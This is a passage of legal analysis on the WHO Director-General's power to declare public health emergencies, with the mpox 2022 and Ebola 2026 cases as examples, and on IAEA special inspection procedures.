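Mpox, then called monkeypox, had caused outbreaks in several African countries for years without being declared a PHEIC. In the spring of 2022 it spread in countries that had not reported it before, and many patients had no known link to the places where it was endemic. *What is a public health emergency?* (Ravelo, 2022) reports that when the committee first met, on 23 June, three members favoured a declaration and 11 wanted more data, by Tedros's account. Tedros followed the majority, who also described developments that should prompt a reassessment.

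By 6 July the WHO had reports of more than 6,000 cases in 58 countries, over 80% of them in Europe, and Tedros thought testing was missing many more. The committee met again on 21 July. Nine members reportedly opposed a declaration and six supported one. Two days later Tedros declared a PHEIC anyway. He said the virus had spread rapidly around the world in ways scientists understood too little, and that the outbreak met the criteria.

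He clearly had the legal power to do this, but he was setting aside nine of the 15 experts he had asked.

The published numbers showed that most members were against him, but also that support had grown from three of 14 to six of 15 in a month. A statement that the committee "did not reach a consensus" would have concealed both facts. Counting members' positions is in tension with the WHO's ban on expert committees voting on scientific questions, but it had happened before. Eccleston-Turner's *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* reports that the COVID-19 committee held the first known vote on 22 January 2020, which ended in a tie.

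Some of the opposition may have had more to do with the yes-or-no alert than with the outbreak. Gostin, who wanted a declaration in June, told Ravelo that the committee would clearly have chosen an intermediate level if the Regulations had offered one.

Gostin also thought that African countries could fairly complain of a double standard. Mpox hospitalized and killed a much larger share of its patients in Africa, yet it had never prompted the same urgency there. A Director-General who overrules the committee has to answer that complaint personally.

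### Ebola in May 2026

The WHO learned of the Bundibugyo outbreak late. A provincial laboratory in the Congolese city of Bunia tested the first samples with the standard Ebola assay, which is designed for a different species of the virus, and the results were negative. A national laboratory in Kinshasa then identified Bundibugyo virus. *Day Zero* (2026), a statement by IPPS, a secretariat that promotes faster development of tests, drugs and vaccines, lists the testing problem as one cause of a four-week gap in detection.

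Health authorities declared the Ebola outbreak on 15 May, and Tedros declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) early on Sunday 17 May. According to EMJ's *Emergency Committee Convene on Ebola*, he told the World Health Assembly that he was the first Director-General to declare one before convening a committee, and added, "I did not do this lightly".

| Date in 2026 | Step | Cases known at about that time |
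|---|---|---|
| 16 May | WHO collects the counts behind the declaration | DRC: 8 confirmed and 246 suspected cases, 80 suspected deaths. Uganda: 2 confirmed cases |
| 17 May | Tedros declares a PHEIC, decides that it is not a pandemic emergency and issues interim advice | As above |
| 19 May | The committee meets for the first time and agrees on both points | By 20 May, DRC: 51 confirmed cases. Uganda: 2. In all, almost 600 suspected cases and 139 suspected deaths |
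| 22 May | Tedros issues temporary recommendations | Uganda: still 2 confirmed cases |
| 18 August | The committee meets again, and Tedros accepts its advice that the PHEIC continues | By 23 August, DRC: 5,584 confirmed cases |
| 24 August | Tedros issues new recommendations | |
| 17 November | The committee meets for the third time | DRC: 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths |
| 18 November | Tedros decides that the PHEIC continues | |

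The 20 May figures come from Tedros's briefing that day (WHO, 2026), and the August count from WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026). WHO seems to have replaced its temporary recommendations slightly late. They lapse after three months, so the first set ran out on 22 August and the second on 24 November, but WHO announced their replacements two and three days later, respectively. Unless Tedros extended the old sets, none were in force in between.

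The early declaration did not contain the epidemic. Uganda stopped transmission, and by the committee's August meeting it had found no new cases since 16 July. The disease kept spreading in the DRC, and by November the epidemic was the second largest on record for Ebola, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*. Infections and deaths were rising about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic.

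Fighting kept health teams out of some areas, and some health workers had gone unpaid since August. The Director-General has no power over either problem. The scale of the epidemic confirms that the May declaration was not a false alarm. This case is therefore a poor test of the power to declare an emergency before the committee meets, because the committee's absence would matter most if the Director-General were wrong.

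### The dispute over Article 12

Two paragraphs of Article 12 seem to conflict. Under paragraph 2, once the affected state agrees with the Director-General's "preliminary determination", the committee advises only on temporary recommendations. Paragraph 4(c) lists the committee's advice among the matters the Director-General must consider before any determination, with no exception for cases where the state agrees.

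Reza Khabook, a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Cologne, gives an account of the procedure on Völkerrechtsblog that supports Tedros. He writes that the committee has a say in the determination itself only if the state does not agree. He says the 2026 declaration has "procedural grounding" and does not consider it unilateral, because the Director-General had to consult the affected states first.

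Eccleston-Turner's article lends support to the stricter reading. He calls the committee "central" to the process and quotes Article 48, under which it "shall provide its views" on whether an event is a PHEIC. He was writing in 2020 about COVID-19 and the older text, but the committee's advice is still on the list of matters to consider. Neither lawyer directly addresses the conflict between the two paragraphs.

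There are two more arguments for the strict reading:

- The word "preliminary" suggests that something must happen before the determination becomes final, and the committee's advice is an obvious candidate.
- From 2009 until 2026, every Director-General heard a committee before declaring a PHEIC.

The second argument is weaker. Under international law, consistent practice can help settle what a treaty means, but mainly when it reflects the understanding of the states that are party to it. Directors-General may have asked the committee first only because it was prudent.

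The strict reading also fits poorly with the rest of paragraph 4, where the first item listed is information provided by the affected state. If every item had to exist before a declaration, a government could block one by sending nothing, which the 2005 Regulations were meant to prevent. The list must therefore mean that the Director-General considers whichever items are available.

A defender of the strict reading could answer that government data and committee advice differ, because the Director-General cannot force a government to send data but can convene a committee at any time. If the duty covers only advice that already exists, a Director-General can avoid it by not asking for any.

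This is a good reply, but the strict reading has another problem. If the committee must always advise on the determination first, there is little reason for paragraph 2 to mention only its views on recommendations when the state agrees. Under the permissive reading, each provision has a purpose. Paragraph 2 covers cases where the state agrees, and the duty in paragraph 4(c) applies when the state objects or the Director-General chooses to ask the committee. The permissive reading is therefore better, though not by much.

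The WHO did not argue the point in its announcement of the declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). It cited paragraph 2 and listed what Tedros had considered: information from the two states, the scientific evidence and the risks. The list omitted the committee's advice, which did not exist, and the existing decision instrument in Annex 2, but the words "inter alia" before it allow for both omissions.

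A court is unlikely to rule on this question because, under Article 56, a dispute between the WHO and a state over the meaning of the Regulations goes to the World Health Assembly. The Assembly opened the day after the declaration.

### What took the committee's place

Three other checks partly made up for the missing advice. One was the agreement of the two affected states. Tedros consulted both health ministers and thanked their governments for their "frankness in assessing the risk" to other countries. But in its statements the WHO said only that he consulted them, not that the governments agreed, although the shorter route in paragraph 2 depends on their agreement. His thanks imply that they agreed, and nothing suggests that either government objected. Publishing each government's answer would take little effort and would remove any doubt about the legal basis.

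Even clear agreement to a declaration protects only the states that give it. A declaration can also harm neighbouring states, which the Director-General has no duty to consult. Within days of the declaration, the United States and Canada had restricted travellers from South Sudan as well as from the two affected countries.

Tedros also published his reasons. Mullen and colleagues had criticized committees for not naming the criteria they relied on, and the WHO's statement of 17 May did better than many of the 66 they reviewed. It took the three criteria in turn and gave evidence for each:

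- **An extraordinary event.** The reasons included at least four deaths among health workers, clusters of unexplained deaths across Ituri, and the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment. The WHO inferred from the share of positive samples that the outbreak was potentially much larger than the reported cases suggested.
- **A risk to other states.** Two people who had travelled from the DRC had tested positive in Kampala within 24 hours of each other, with no apparent link between them.
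- **A possible need for a coordinated response.** The WHO thought international cooperation was necessary to find out how far the virus had spread and to scale up control measures.

The first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, in someone who had returned from Ituri. A confirmatory test was negative, and the WHO corrected the text the same day. The other evidence was enough to justify the declaration without this case. A committee might not have caught the error either, since it would have worked from the same laboratory reports.

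The statement also marks a change from January 2020, when Tedros held off on declaring a PHEIC because COVID-19 was not yet a global emergency. In May 2026 he declared one for Ebola when the WHO rated the regional risk as high but the global risk as low. That decision fits the definition of a PHEIC better than the earlier one.

The last check was the committee itself, which met two days after the declaration. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee's advice "aligned" with Tedros's decision. Tedros did not limit the committee to advising on recommendations, as paragraph 2 would have allowed, so it also advised on whether the event was a PHEIC and whether it was a pandemic emergency. This partly made up for the omission under paragraph 4(c).

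Advice given after a declaration is weaker evidence of what committee members think than advice given before it. By 19 May governments and newspapers around the world had reported the emergency. A member with doubts would have had to contradict a public decision by the official who had picked the committee, during an Assembly that was discussing the outbreak. The case was strong and the members may well have agreed with it, but we cannot tell from the outcome whether they would have felt free to disagree.

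On the recommendations, the committee's meeting seems to have made more difference. On 17 May the WHO had already published several pages of "WHO advice", provisional until the committee met. The version of 22 May added several things:

- food, money and psychological support for people whose movements governments restrict
- negotiated security corridors so that health teams can reach patients
- quarterly reports from every state on how it is carrying out the recommendations

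The WHO also dropped a flat instruction that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. In the new text, it did not recommend suspending flights or denying entry "at the time" of issue, and it told governments to discourage travel to affected areas. WHO staff may have made some of these changes themselves.

The interim advice raises a smaller legal problem. The Director-General must hear the committee before issuing temporary recommendations, and Tedros waited until 22 May to issue any under that name. But governments had already had similar advice for five days, and the difference would have mattered little to a ministry because neither document was binding. The WHO routinely gives advice outside the formal procedure, as it did on COVID-19, so the duty to consult does little to stop the Director-General from advising governments before hearing the committee.

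### If the committee or a state had objected

If the committee had advised on 19 May that the event was not a PHEIC, the declaration would have remained in force, because no article makes it depend on later advice. Tedros would have had to publish the committee's views and decide whether to keep the emergency in place. He could have kept it against the committee's advice, as with mpox, but without having heard the objections before he acted. Or he could have ended it after consulting the two governments, and the WHO would have withdrawn its formal alert within days of raising it.

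Withdrawal would not have undone much of the damage. Airlines, insurers and foreign governments react to the announcement, and a government that has closed its border may keep it closed even if a committee in Geneva disagrees. The next warning would also have been less credible. It is therefore easier to stop a mistaken declaration before it is announced than to correct it afterward.

If the DRC had objected, Tedros would have had to wait for the 48-hour consultation to end and hear the committee before declaring. If he had consulted the government on 16 May, the 48 hours would have ended on 18 May. The committee met on 19 May anyway, so the objection would have delayed the declaration by about two days.

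A hostile government could have done more harm by withholding information. The national laboratory in Kinshasa had identified the virus, and most of the case counts came from Congolese health authorities. The Regulations let the Director-General proceed when a government refuses to agree, but they provide no equally good remedy when it refuses to share data.

The Regulations do not settle whether an objection from Uganda alone, which had two imported cases, would also have been a lack of consensus, so the cautious course would have been to treat it as one.

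### The case for acting first

The committees' record is the best argument for letting the Director-General act first. In October 2018, the committee on the earlier Congolese Ebola outbreak was "deeply concerned" but advised against a declaration "at this time", according to WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018). It changed its advice only in July 2019.

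Eccleston-Turner objects to similar wording from the COVID-19 committee in January 2020. Timing is not among the criteria in Article 1, and he argues that Article 48 does not let the committee consider anything beyond those criteria. His argument supports both sides, because he regards the committee as essential but also thinks the criteria were met on 22 January and that the WHO broke its own rules by not declaring then. A Director-General who shares his view of the law has a reason not to wait for a committee that might apply the wrong test.

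Speed is a fairly weak argument for declaring before the committee meets. Confirmed cases in the DRC rose from 51 on 20 May to 5,584 on 23 August, doubling about every 14 days. At that rate, waiting two days for the committee would have allowed about 10% more cases. The figure is probably lower, because laboratories were also catching up with older infections and a declaration does not stop transmission immediately. The WHO could also have shortened the wait by convening the committee at once by telephone, as Chan did over swine flu.

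The timing may have had a political value that case counts don't measure. Health ministers were arriving in Geneva for the Assembly, and IPPS noted that the declaration came on the eve of the meeting. Tedros could address them about an emergency he had already declared.

### The case against

Director-General Tedros could have heard the committee first and overruled it immediately if it disagreed with him. He did this over mpox in 2022, and had to explain publicly why he thought nine experts were wrong. Acting first in 2026 saved two days and let him announce his decision before anyone could put him in that position again.

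That matters little in a case as strong as this one, with a deadly virus in two countries, deaths among health workers and no vaccine. But later Directors-General may rely on the precedent when the evidence is weaker. The permissive reading of Article 12 applies whenever the affected state agrees, however weak the evidence, and a government may agree because a declaration can bring in foreign money and attention. If a government and a Director-General both want an emergency declared, the committee is the only other body the Regulations involve in the decision.

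Tedros promised to convene a committee "as soon as possible" and did so in two days, but no article requires a Director-General to act that quickly. Another Director-General could wait to convene the committee until the first recommendations were needed, and could publish interim advice in the meantime.

On balance, the 2026 declaration was justified, and acting first did little harm because the committee met so soon afterward. The precedent would be safer if the rules set a fixed deadline for that meeting and required the director-general to ask the committee about the determination itself, neither of which would have delayed Tedros.

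### Africa CDC's separate power

Africa CDC's rules let it declare a public health emergency of continental security (PHECS) without the WHO's consent. It issued its mpox alert in August 2024, a day before the WHO's. Gostin's remark about a double standard helps explain why African governments would want this power, since the WHO issued its 2022 mpox alert only after the disease had spread in Europe.

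In May 2026 the order was reversed. Tedros declared the Ebola emergency while Africa CDC was still consulting its panel of advisers, the Emergency Consultative Group, on whether to declare a PHECS, according to IPPS. Africa CDC reported 336 suspected cases and 88 suspected deaths on 17 May, compared with the 246 and 80 that the WHO had given for the day before. Another day of reports may explain part of the gap.

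Two officials with separate powers can issue conflicting declarations, and a government may not know which to follow. In this outbreak the agencies avoided much of that problem by working together. They jointly lead the team that supports the response across the continent, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

The United States had proposed something similar within the WHO during the negotiations on the Regulations. As Ravelo describes it, the proposal would have let a WHO regional director declare a public health emergency of regional concern before the event became a PHEIC. States left this out of the 2024 amendments, so the Director-General is still the only WHO official who can formally declare an emergency. Africa CDC can raise an alarm if a Director-General waits too long, but it cannot cancel a PHEIC that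 it thinks premature.

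## What a declaration does, and how it ends

A PHEIC creates more legal duties for the WHO than for governments. The WHO must coordinate the response and support any state that asks for help or accepts an offer of it. Under the amended Article 13, the Director-General must also assess which medicines, vaccines and equipment countries need and whether they can get and afford them, and publish the results. If a government requests the technical file on a product, the WHO must send it within 30 days, provided the manufacturer agrees. Governments must help each other on request, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources", according to the European Commission's comparison of the texts.

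The Director-General must also issue temporary recommendations, which can cover travellers, baggage, cargo and health products. These are not binding, so an airline has to follow one only if its own government has adopted it. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) reports that states considered a proposal to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition during the negotiations on the 2024 amendments. They left the definition unchanged.

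### The duty to justify going further

Governments may do more than the WHO recommends, and Article 43 sets the conditions. Suppose that the WHO recommends only health checks on passengers leaving the invented port city, and the neighbouring country bars everyone who comes from there for six months. Under the wording in WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) and the 2024 changes, the neighbour's duties run as follows:

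1. It must base the ban on scientific principles, the available evidence and any WHO advice. The ban must not restrict travel more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect health as well.
2. Within 48 hours of starting the ban, it must inform the WHO of the measure and the health reasons for it. This deadline applies only to measures that significantly interfere with international traffic, which generally means refusing entry or departure, or causing a delay of more than 24 hours. It does not apply to anything the WHO itself recommended.
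3. It must also give the WHO the relevant scientific information, which the WHO passes on to other states. This duty has no deadline.
4. The WHO may ask it to reconsider.
5. The port city's government may ask for talks, either directly or through the Director-General, who can now help to arrange them. The Director-General's role here is the main change the 2024 amendments made to Article 43.
6. Within three months it must review the ban.

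If the neighbour keeps the ban after all this, the Regulations provide no penalty. The port city's government could start a formal dispute, but it would first have to negotiate.

Some summaries make the duty sound stricter than it is. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026) applies the 48-hour deadline to the scientific information too. Reza Khabook writes on Völkerrechtsblog that states must revise or remove measures the WHO finds unjustified, but under the treaty the WHO can only ask them to reconsider.

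Article 43 also applies to public health risks that are not PHEICs, so these duties exist without a declaration. After a declaration, the WHO publishes recommendations that other governments can use to judge a ban. A government that does less than the WHO recommends has no comparable duty to explain itself.

According to Nannini and Burci, the Regulations provide no way to monitor whether states follow recommendations, and the WHO's annual report to the Assembly gives only overall figures, broken down at most by region. Villarreal (2022) points out in *Pandemics, Expertise and Deliberation at the International Level* that the WHO's account of the 2020 travel restrictions did not name the states that had imposed them.

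### Governments and courts that rely on a declaration

Khabook reports that during COVID-19 governments routinely cited the PHEIC in executive decrees and used it to justify restrictions, and that courts considered it when judging whether those restrictions were lawful and proportionate. He refers to research without naming a study, so his account is good evidence that this happened but not of how often the PHEIC decided a case.

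*COVID-19 in Brazil* reports that the country adjusted its legal framework for isolation and quarantine before it had a confirmed case. The law of 6 February 2020 not only cited the international emergency in its title but also barred the health minister from keeping the national emergency in force longer than the WHO's. The WHO's decision therefore limited a government's domestic powers, contrary to what people who fear the WHO usually expect.

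Most legislatures have not made this link. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states* (2024), a review in *The Lancet*, found that national legislation mentioned the PHEIC in only 16% of the countries studied and used the term "pandemic" in 37.5%. The abstract says 28 countries, but 37.5% of 28 is not a whole number, while 37.5% of 48 is 18. The review covered legislation and not decrees, so it is compatible with Khabook's account. In most countries a PHEIC has no automatic effect, but ministers can still use it as a reason to act.

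The WHO sometimes recommends that governments use their own emergency laws. During the West African Ebola epidemic, it advised heads of government in the affected countries to "declare a national emergency", without specifying what kind, according to *Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19*. In August 2026, the WHO issued temporary recommendations advising the Democratic Republic of the Congo to declare or maintain a health emergency "in accordance with domestic laws".

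Villarreal (2016), in *Pandemic Declarations of the World Health Organization*, argues that non-binding acts like the 2009 pandemic declaration can still constrain what states decide, and counts them as an exercise of authority. How much they constrain a state probably depends on how much it needs the WHO. A government that relies on foreign money and health workers to fight an outbreak will find the WHO's advice much harder to refuse.

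### The travel bans of 2026

On 17 May 2026 the WHO told governments not to close their borders or restrict travel over Ebola. Within days, the United States barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of nationality. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days and explicitly linked this to the football World Cup.

Article 43 allows both governments to go further than the WHO, so ignoring the WHO's advice was not in itself a breach. The bans themselves are difficult to defend. The Regulations require states to apply health measures without discrimination, and a traveller's risk of carrying Ebola depends on where they have been, not on their passport. The lists of countries were also a poor guide to the risk. South Sudan was listed although it was not one of the two affected states when Tedros declared the emergency,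 and the disease later reached Kenya and Nigeria, which were on neither list. Khabook adds that travel restrictions in past outbreaks delayed the spread of disease but did not prevent it, and that their effect faded unless governments also tested people and traced contacts.

Governments have some reason to distrust the WHO's advice on travel. In January 2020 it advised all states against travel restrictions over COVID-19 and, according to Villarreal, cited no scientific evidence. He suggests that the evidence may not have existed, that the WHO may have been considering China's interests, or both. A growing number of governments ignored the advice, and China eventually imposed restrictions of its own. The WHO began to revise its wording within days and made its formal recommendation more qualified on 30 April 2020. Several of the governments that had controlled the virus best, including New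 Zealand and Singapore, had used travel bans.

That experience is weaker evidence for travel bans against Ebola. Delay is valuable when cases double every four days and the virus spreads through the air before people know they are ill. Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are already sick, so health workers can find and isolate them. A ban may make this work harder if it disrupts flights and supplies.

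The United States also negotiated a quarantine centre for its own citizens on a Kenyan military base, with American staff and no role for Kenyan health authorities. Article 43 does not clearly cover measures that one state takes on another's territory. The Kenyan High Court stopped this measure, the only one Khabook describes that was stopped.

### The US withdrawal and two opposite complaints

Critics complain both that the WHO can override governments and that it is powerless. The US government has said something close to each.

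On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. He said in the order that the organization had mishandled COVID-19 and other crises, had failed to reform, could not show independence from member states' political influence, and demanded far more money from the United States than from China. This is mostly a complaint that the WHO was too weak to stand up to governments. Six months later, Rubio and Kennedy rejected the amendments to the Regulations as a threat to national sovereignty. These views are consistent, since an organization that gave in to one government is a poor candidate for more authority over the rest. But they call for different reforms, because making the WHO more independent of China would also make it more independent of the United States.

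The American withdrawal remains legally unclear. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but the United States reserved the right to leave when it joined in 1948, on condition that it gave one year's notice and paid what it owed for that year. The notice period has expired, but the Straits Times' *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our ‘dangerous’ times* (2026) reported in May that Washington still owed about US$260 million for 2024 and 2025, and that the WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal. The Executive Board discussed Argentina's withdrawal in January 2026 but not the American one, and diplomats told the newspaper that most governments preferred to leave the question open. Because the United States rejected only the amendments, the 2005 text of Article 43 probably still applied to its Ebola ban.

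The WHO cannot legally override states, though some complain that it does. The 2026 bans show that a government can openly refuse its advice, and the Regulations offer no way to make that government comply. The complaint has more merit when it concerns people rather than governments. A minister who wants to close schools or confine people to their homes can cite the WHO's declaration, and a court may give it weight, but the people affected had no say in it and cannot challenge it in Geneva. A contributor to International Health Policies, a global health newsletter, similarly objects that international health bodies extended their influence over policy during COVID-19 without matching accountability.

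The Director-General has the most influence over the state where the outbreak is. That state loses visitors and trade as soon as the Director-General declares an emergency, and it depends on the help that follows. It is also the least able to withstand a mistake. The Director-General has the least influence over rich governments that impose bans in response to outbreaks elsewhere, and the complaint that the WHO is powerless fits them.

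### Time limits and how an emergency ends

The Regulations limit how long temporary recommendations can last but set no time limit on the emergency itself. Each set lasts three months and can be extended by up to three months at a time, once the Director-General has heard the Emergency Committee. Under Article 15(3), the recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the Director-General determines that the event is a PHEIC.

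The Assembly meets every May, so the length of this limit depends on the date of the declaration. Tedros declared the 2026 Ebola emergency one day before an Assembly opened. That Assembly counted as the first, so the limit falls in May 2027, about a year after the declaration. If he had declared it in June, the limit would have fallen in May 2028.

The emergency ends only when the Director-General decides that it has. Under Article 12(5), the Director-General must first consult the states where it occurred and then follow the Article 49 procedure, which means hearing the committee. The committee's advice is not binding here either. Only an affected state may propose an end and put its case to the committee. The Regulations do not give the Assembly the power to end an emergency.

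The 2024 amendments added a requirement that the event no longer meet the definition of a PHEIC before the emergency can end. They also list what the Director-General must consider, including the committee's advice. The shorter route for declaring an emergency when the affected state agrees does not apply to ending one, so the Director-General must hear the committee first.

A Director-General has good reasons to end an emergency late. If the disease returns soon afterwards, people will remember who called off the alert. Keeping it in place for another three months does the WHO very little harm. Airlines, travellers and countries that depend on tourism may lose money because of the delay, but they can seldom show how much of their loss came from the formal alert rather than the disease.

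### COVID-19 and polio

| Emergency | Declared | Second Assembly after the declaration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | May 2015 | Still in force in February 2024 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | May 2021 | Ended 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | May 2024 | Ended May 2023 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 17 May 2026 | May 2027 | Continuing in November 2026 |

The COVID-19 emergency lasted more than three years, and the Emergency Committee met 15 times. Temporary recommendations should have ended with the World Health Assembly of May 2021, but Tedros issued his last set on 5 May 2023, almost two years later.

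The polio recommendations exceeded the limit by much more. They should have stopped in May 2015, but the WHO kept renewing them, and the emergency was almost ten years old when Nannini and Burci wrote in February 2024. At its 37th meeting, in December 2023, the polio committee acknowledged concerns about the emergency's length and called for work on alternatives, including long-term recommendations.

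Keeping the polio alert can be defended because vaccination has brought the disease close to eradication, and a few neglected outbreaks could undo decades of work. But it is hard to call a situation extraordinary after ten years, and since September 2025, when the 2024 amendments entered into force, the Regulations have expressly tied the end of an emergency to the definition of one, which requires an extraordinary event.

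Article 15 does not provide for any extension past the second Assembly, but the WHO may have got around this limit by treating each decision that an emergency continues as a new determination. In November 2026, for example, it said that the Director-General had "determined that the event continues to constitute" a PHEIC. On this reading, the count of Assemblies starts again every few months, and the Ebola recommendations could already run until May 2028.

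This reading is weak because the Director-General has to decide that an emergency continues in order to keep it, so the limit could never take effect. In August 2026 the WHO labelled each recommendation as extended, modified or new, which treats the sets of recommendations as a series. That weakens another argument the WHO could make, that each set is new and does not "continue" the last one. The more natural reading counts from the first determination, and on that reading the WHO exceeded the limit for both polio and COVID-19, and governments let it do so.

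### Standing recommendations

The Regulations also let the WHO issue standing recommendations, which are non-binding advice for "specific, ongoing public health risks" and do not require a PHEIC. More people are involved in issuing them than in issuing temporary recommendations. The Director-General must ask a Review Committee for advice, states can propose recommendations and submit information, and the Director-General must put the result before the next Assembly.

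Nannini and Burci think states probably wanted the Assembly to have political oversight of long-term measures that could affect travel and trade. Renewing temporary recommendations year after year avoids this oversight, because the Regulations don't require the Director-General to submit them to the Assembly.

The WHO first issued standing recommendations in August 2023, 16 years after the Regulations came into force. Tedros issued them for COVID-19 on 9 August and for mpox on 21 August, about three months after he ended each emergency. Both advised governments to keep up surveillance, report data and maintain national plans. The Regulations do not say how long standing recommendations last, so Tedros chose the expiry dates, 30 April 2025 for COVID-19 and 20 August 2024 for mpox.

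The WHO's standing recommendations on mpox kept some advice in force after the first emergency ended, but they did not prevent a second. The WHO declared the second emergency in August 2024, days before the recommendations were due to expire. Nobody can tell how many governments had followed them, because the WHO doesn't monitor compliance.

States did not create an intermediate alert, and Nannini and Burci suggest that standing recommendations could become more important without one. The Director-General could in principle issue them early in an outbreak, before it becomes a PHEIC. But the Review Committee has to meet first, and under the Regulations the advice is for "routine or periodic application", so standing recommendations suit a slow danger like polio much better than a cluster of pneumonia in a port city.

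### Who reviews the Director-General

A Review Committee can examine how the Director-General handled an emergency. The Director-General appoints its members, sets the date and length of its meetings, and receives its report. To offset this influence, the Regulations forbid changes to the report without the committee's consent and require the Director-General to pass its views to the Assembly or the Executive Board. Fineberg's committee, which reviewed the handling of swine flu, criticized the Director-General who had appointed it.

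The Assembly and the Board can also ask for outside inquiries, which Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022), in *The World Health Organization’s Emergency Powers*, treat as a form of accountability separate from legal responsibility. After the West African epidemic, a panel commissioned by the WHO found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. Eccleston-Turner and McArdle report this finding in *The Law of Responsibility and the World Health Organisation* and examine the delay under the international law on when an organization is responsible for a wrong.

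Villarreal notes that a legal claim would have to show that the WHO broke a legal obligation, and that disagreement with a decision seldom has legal consequences if the WHO followed the procedure. The Regulations set no deadline for a declaration, so it is difficult to show that a late one broke them.

The inquiries have changed some things:

- **Openness.** After swine flu, the WHO began to name committee members and to give fuller reasons for its decisions. Villarreal points out that it did this without any change in the rules.
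- **Organization.** In 2016, after Ebola, the WHO set up a single programme to run its emergency work. This probably helps explain why it responded faster on the ground in the Congo in 2018.
- **Rules.** In January 2022, after the COVID-19 inquiries, the Executive Board urged states to consider amending the Regulations, according to Berman and Sharma. The Board has also had its own committee on emergencies since that year.

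The inquiries have not changed the Director-General's discretion over when to declare, and Ebola is the clearest example. After the panel condemned the delay of 2014, the committee on the next large Ebola outbreak waited nine months before it advised a declaration. The definition was the same, and no member or official had faced a penalty that might have made the next committee act differently.

The amendments also created a committee of all States Parties, which must meet at least once every two years. The committee could give governments more time to discuss emergencies than the Assembly's crowded agenda allows. But Article 54 bis describes it as "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and non-punitive, so it cannot discipline a Director-General or a state that ignores Article 43.

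The Assembly's strongest control over an individual Director-General is the vote on re-election, which Villarreal calls "a mild form of accountability". That control ends after the second election because nobody can serve a third term. Tedros won his second term in May 2022. Two months later he declared the mpox emergency against the majority of his committee, and in 2026 he declared the Ebola emergency before his committee had met. Two cases are weak evidence, and there were good reasons for both decisions, but they fit the Independent Panel's view that an official who no longer needs votes will act more freely.

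After that, the main sanction left to governments is withholding money, which punishes the whole organization for its head's conduct. According to The Straits Times, the Swiss health minister told the Assembly that by May 2026 the WHO's budget had fallen by around 21%, or nearly US$1 billion, and it had eliminated hundreds of jobs. Khabook reports that the WHO reduced or cut programmes in several countries, including the DRC and Uganda, where the Ebola outbreak began.

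## How the IAEA Director General can demand a special inspection

Unlike the WHO, the IAEA has something close to a right of entry. Almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised by treaty to admit IAEA inspectors, and the Director General can ask for a special inspection when routine visits are not enough. The state can refuse, however, and only the Board of Governors can turn the request into a demand. The only publicly known request to an unwilling state was to North Korea in 1993, and the inspectors did not get in.

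### Safeguards agreements

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nuclear material in peaceful use stays out of weapons. Each state signs its own agreement with the Agency, based on a model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The state reports its nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the reports with their own measurements. On routine inspections, they have access only to agreed "strategic points" and the records. The model requires the IAEA to keep these inspections to a minimum, with no more than one a year at a facility that has little nuclear material.

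Routine inspections work well against a state that takes material out of a declared plant, but badly against one that builds a second plant without declaring it, because they don't cover undeclared plants.

### Paragraphs 73, 77 and 18

Paragraph 73 of the model gives two grounds for a special inspection:

- **A special report.** A state must send one when something unusual may have caused a loss of nuclear material, and the Agency may inspect to verify it.
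- **Inadequate information.** The Agency may inspect if it considers that the state's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not adequate for the Agency to do its job.

The second ground is broad because the Agency only has to conclude that it cannot do its work with the information it has. It does not need to prove, or even suspect, that a state is making a weapon. An inspection counts as special if it adds to the routine effort, or if it involves information or places that routine inspectors may not see.

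Paragraph 77 greatly weakens the power to demand a special inspection. The state and the Agency must first consult "forthwith". The Agency may then make extra inspections of declared plants, but it may go to additional locations, such as a hidden plant, only "in agreement with the State".

If the state refuses, the ordinary remedy is slow. Under paragraphs 20 to 22, the two sides consult, the state may ask the Board to consider the question and take part in the discussion, and either side may then go to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. Each side has 30 days to name its arbitrator, but the tribunal has no deadline for deciding. A state could use the delay to clear out a building.

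Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides, on a report from the Director General, that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act without delay, even if arbitration has already begun.

| Power | Who holds it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that information is inadequate (73) | The secretariat, under the Director General | None in the text |
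| Request access to a new location (77) | The Director General | Must consult the state |
| Agree or refuse (77) | The state | The Agency can take a refusal to the Board or to arbitration |
| Settle the dispute (22) | Three arbitrators | No deadline |
| Demand access at once (18) | The Board | Needs a report from the Director General and enough votes |

The Agency has no equivalent at any of these steps of the WHO's Emergency Committee, or of the 48-hour period after which the WHO Director-General can proceed over a state's objection. Tim Eggar, a British minister, confirmed to Parliament that the agreements also set no notice period for special inspections (Hansard, 1992). The Agency asks for access to particular places, and paragraphs 73, 77 and 18 give the Security Council no part in the request. Newspapers have often made the procedure sound more forceful than it is. The National's *IAEA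 considers forced inspection of Syrian nuclear site* describes inspectors who can go anywhere in a country at short notice under a Security Council mandate.

### Iraq and the Board's statement of 1992

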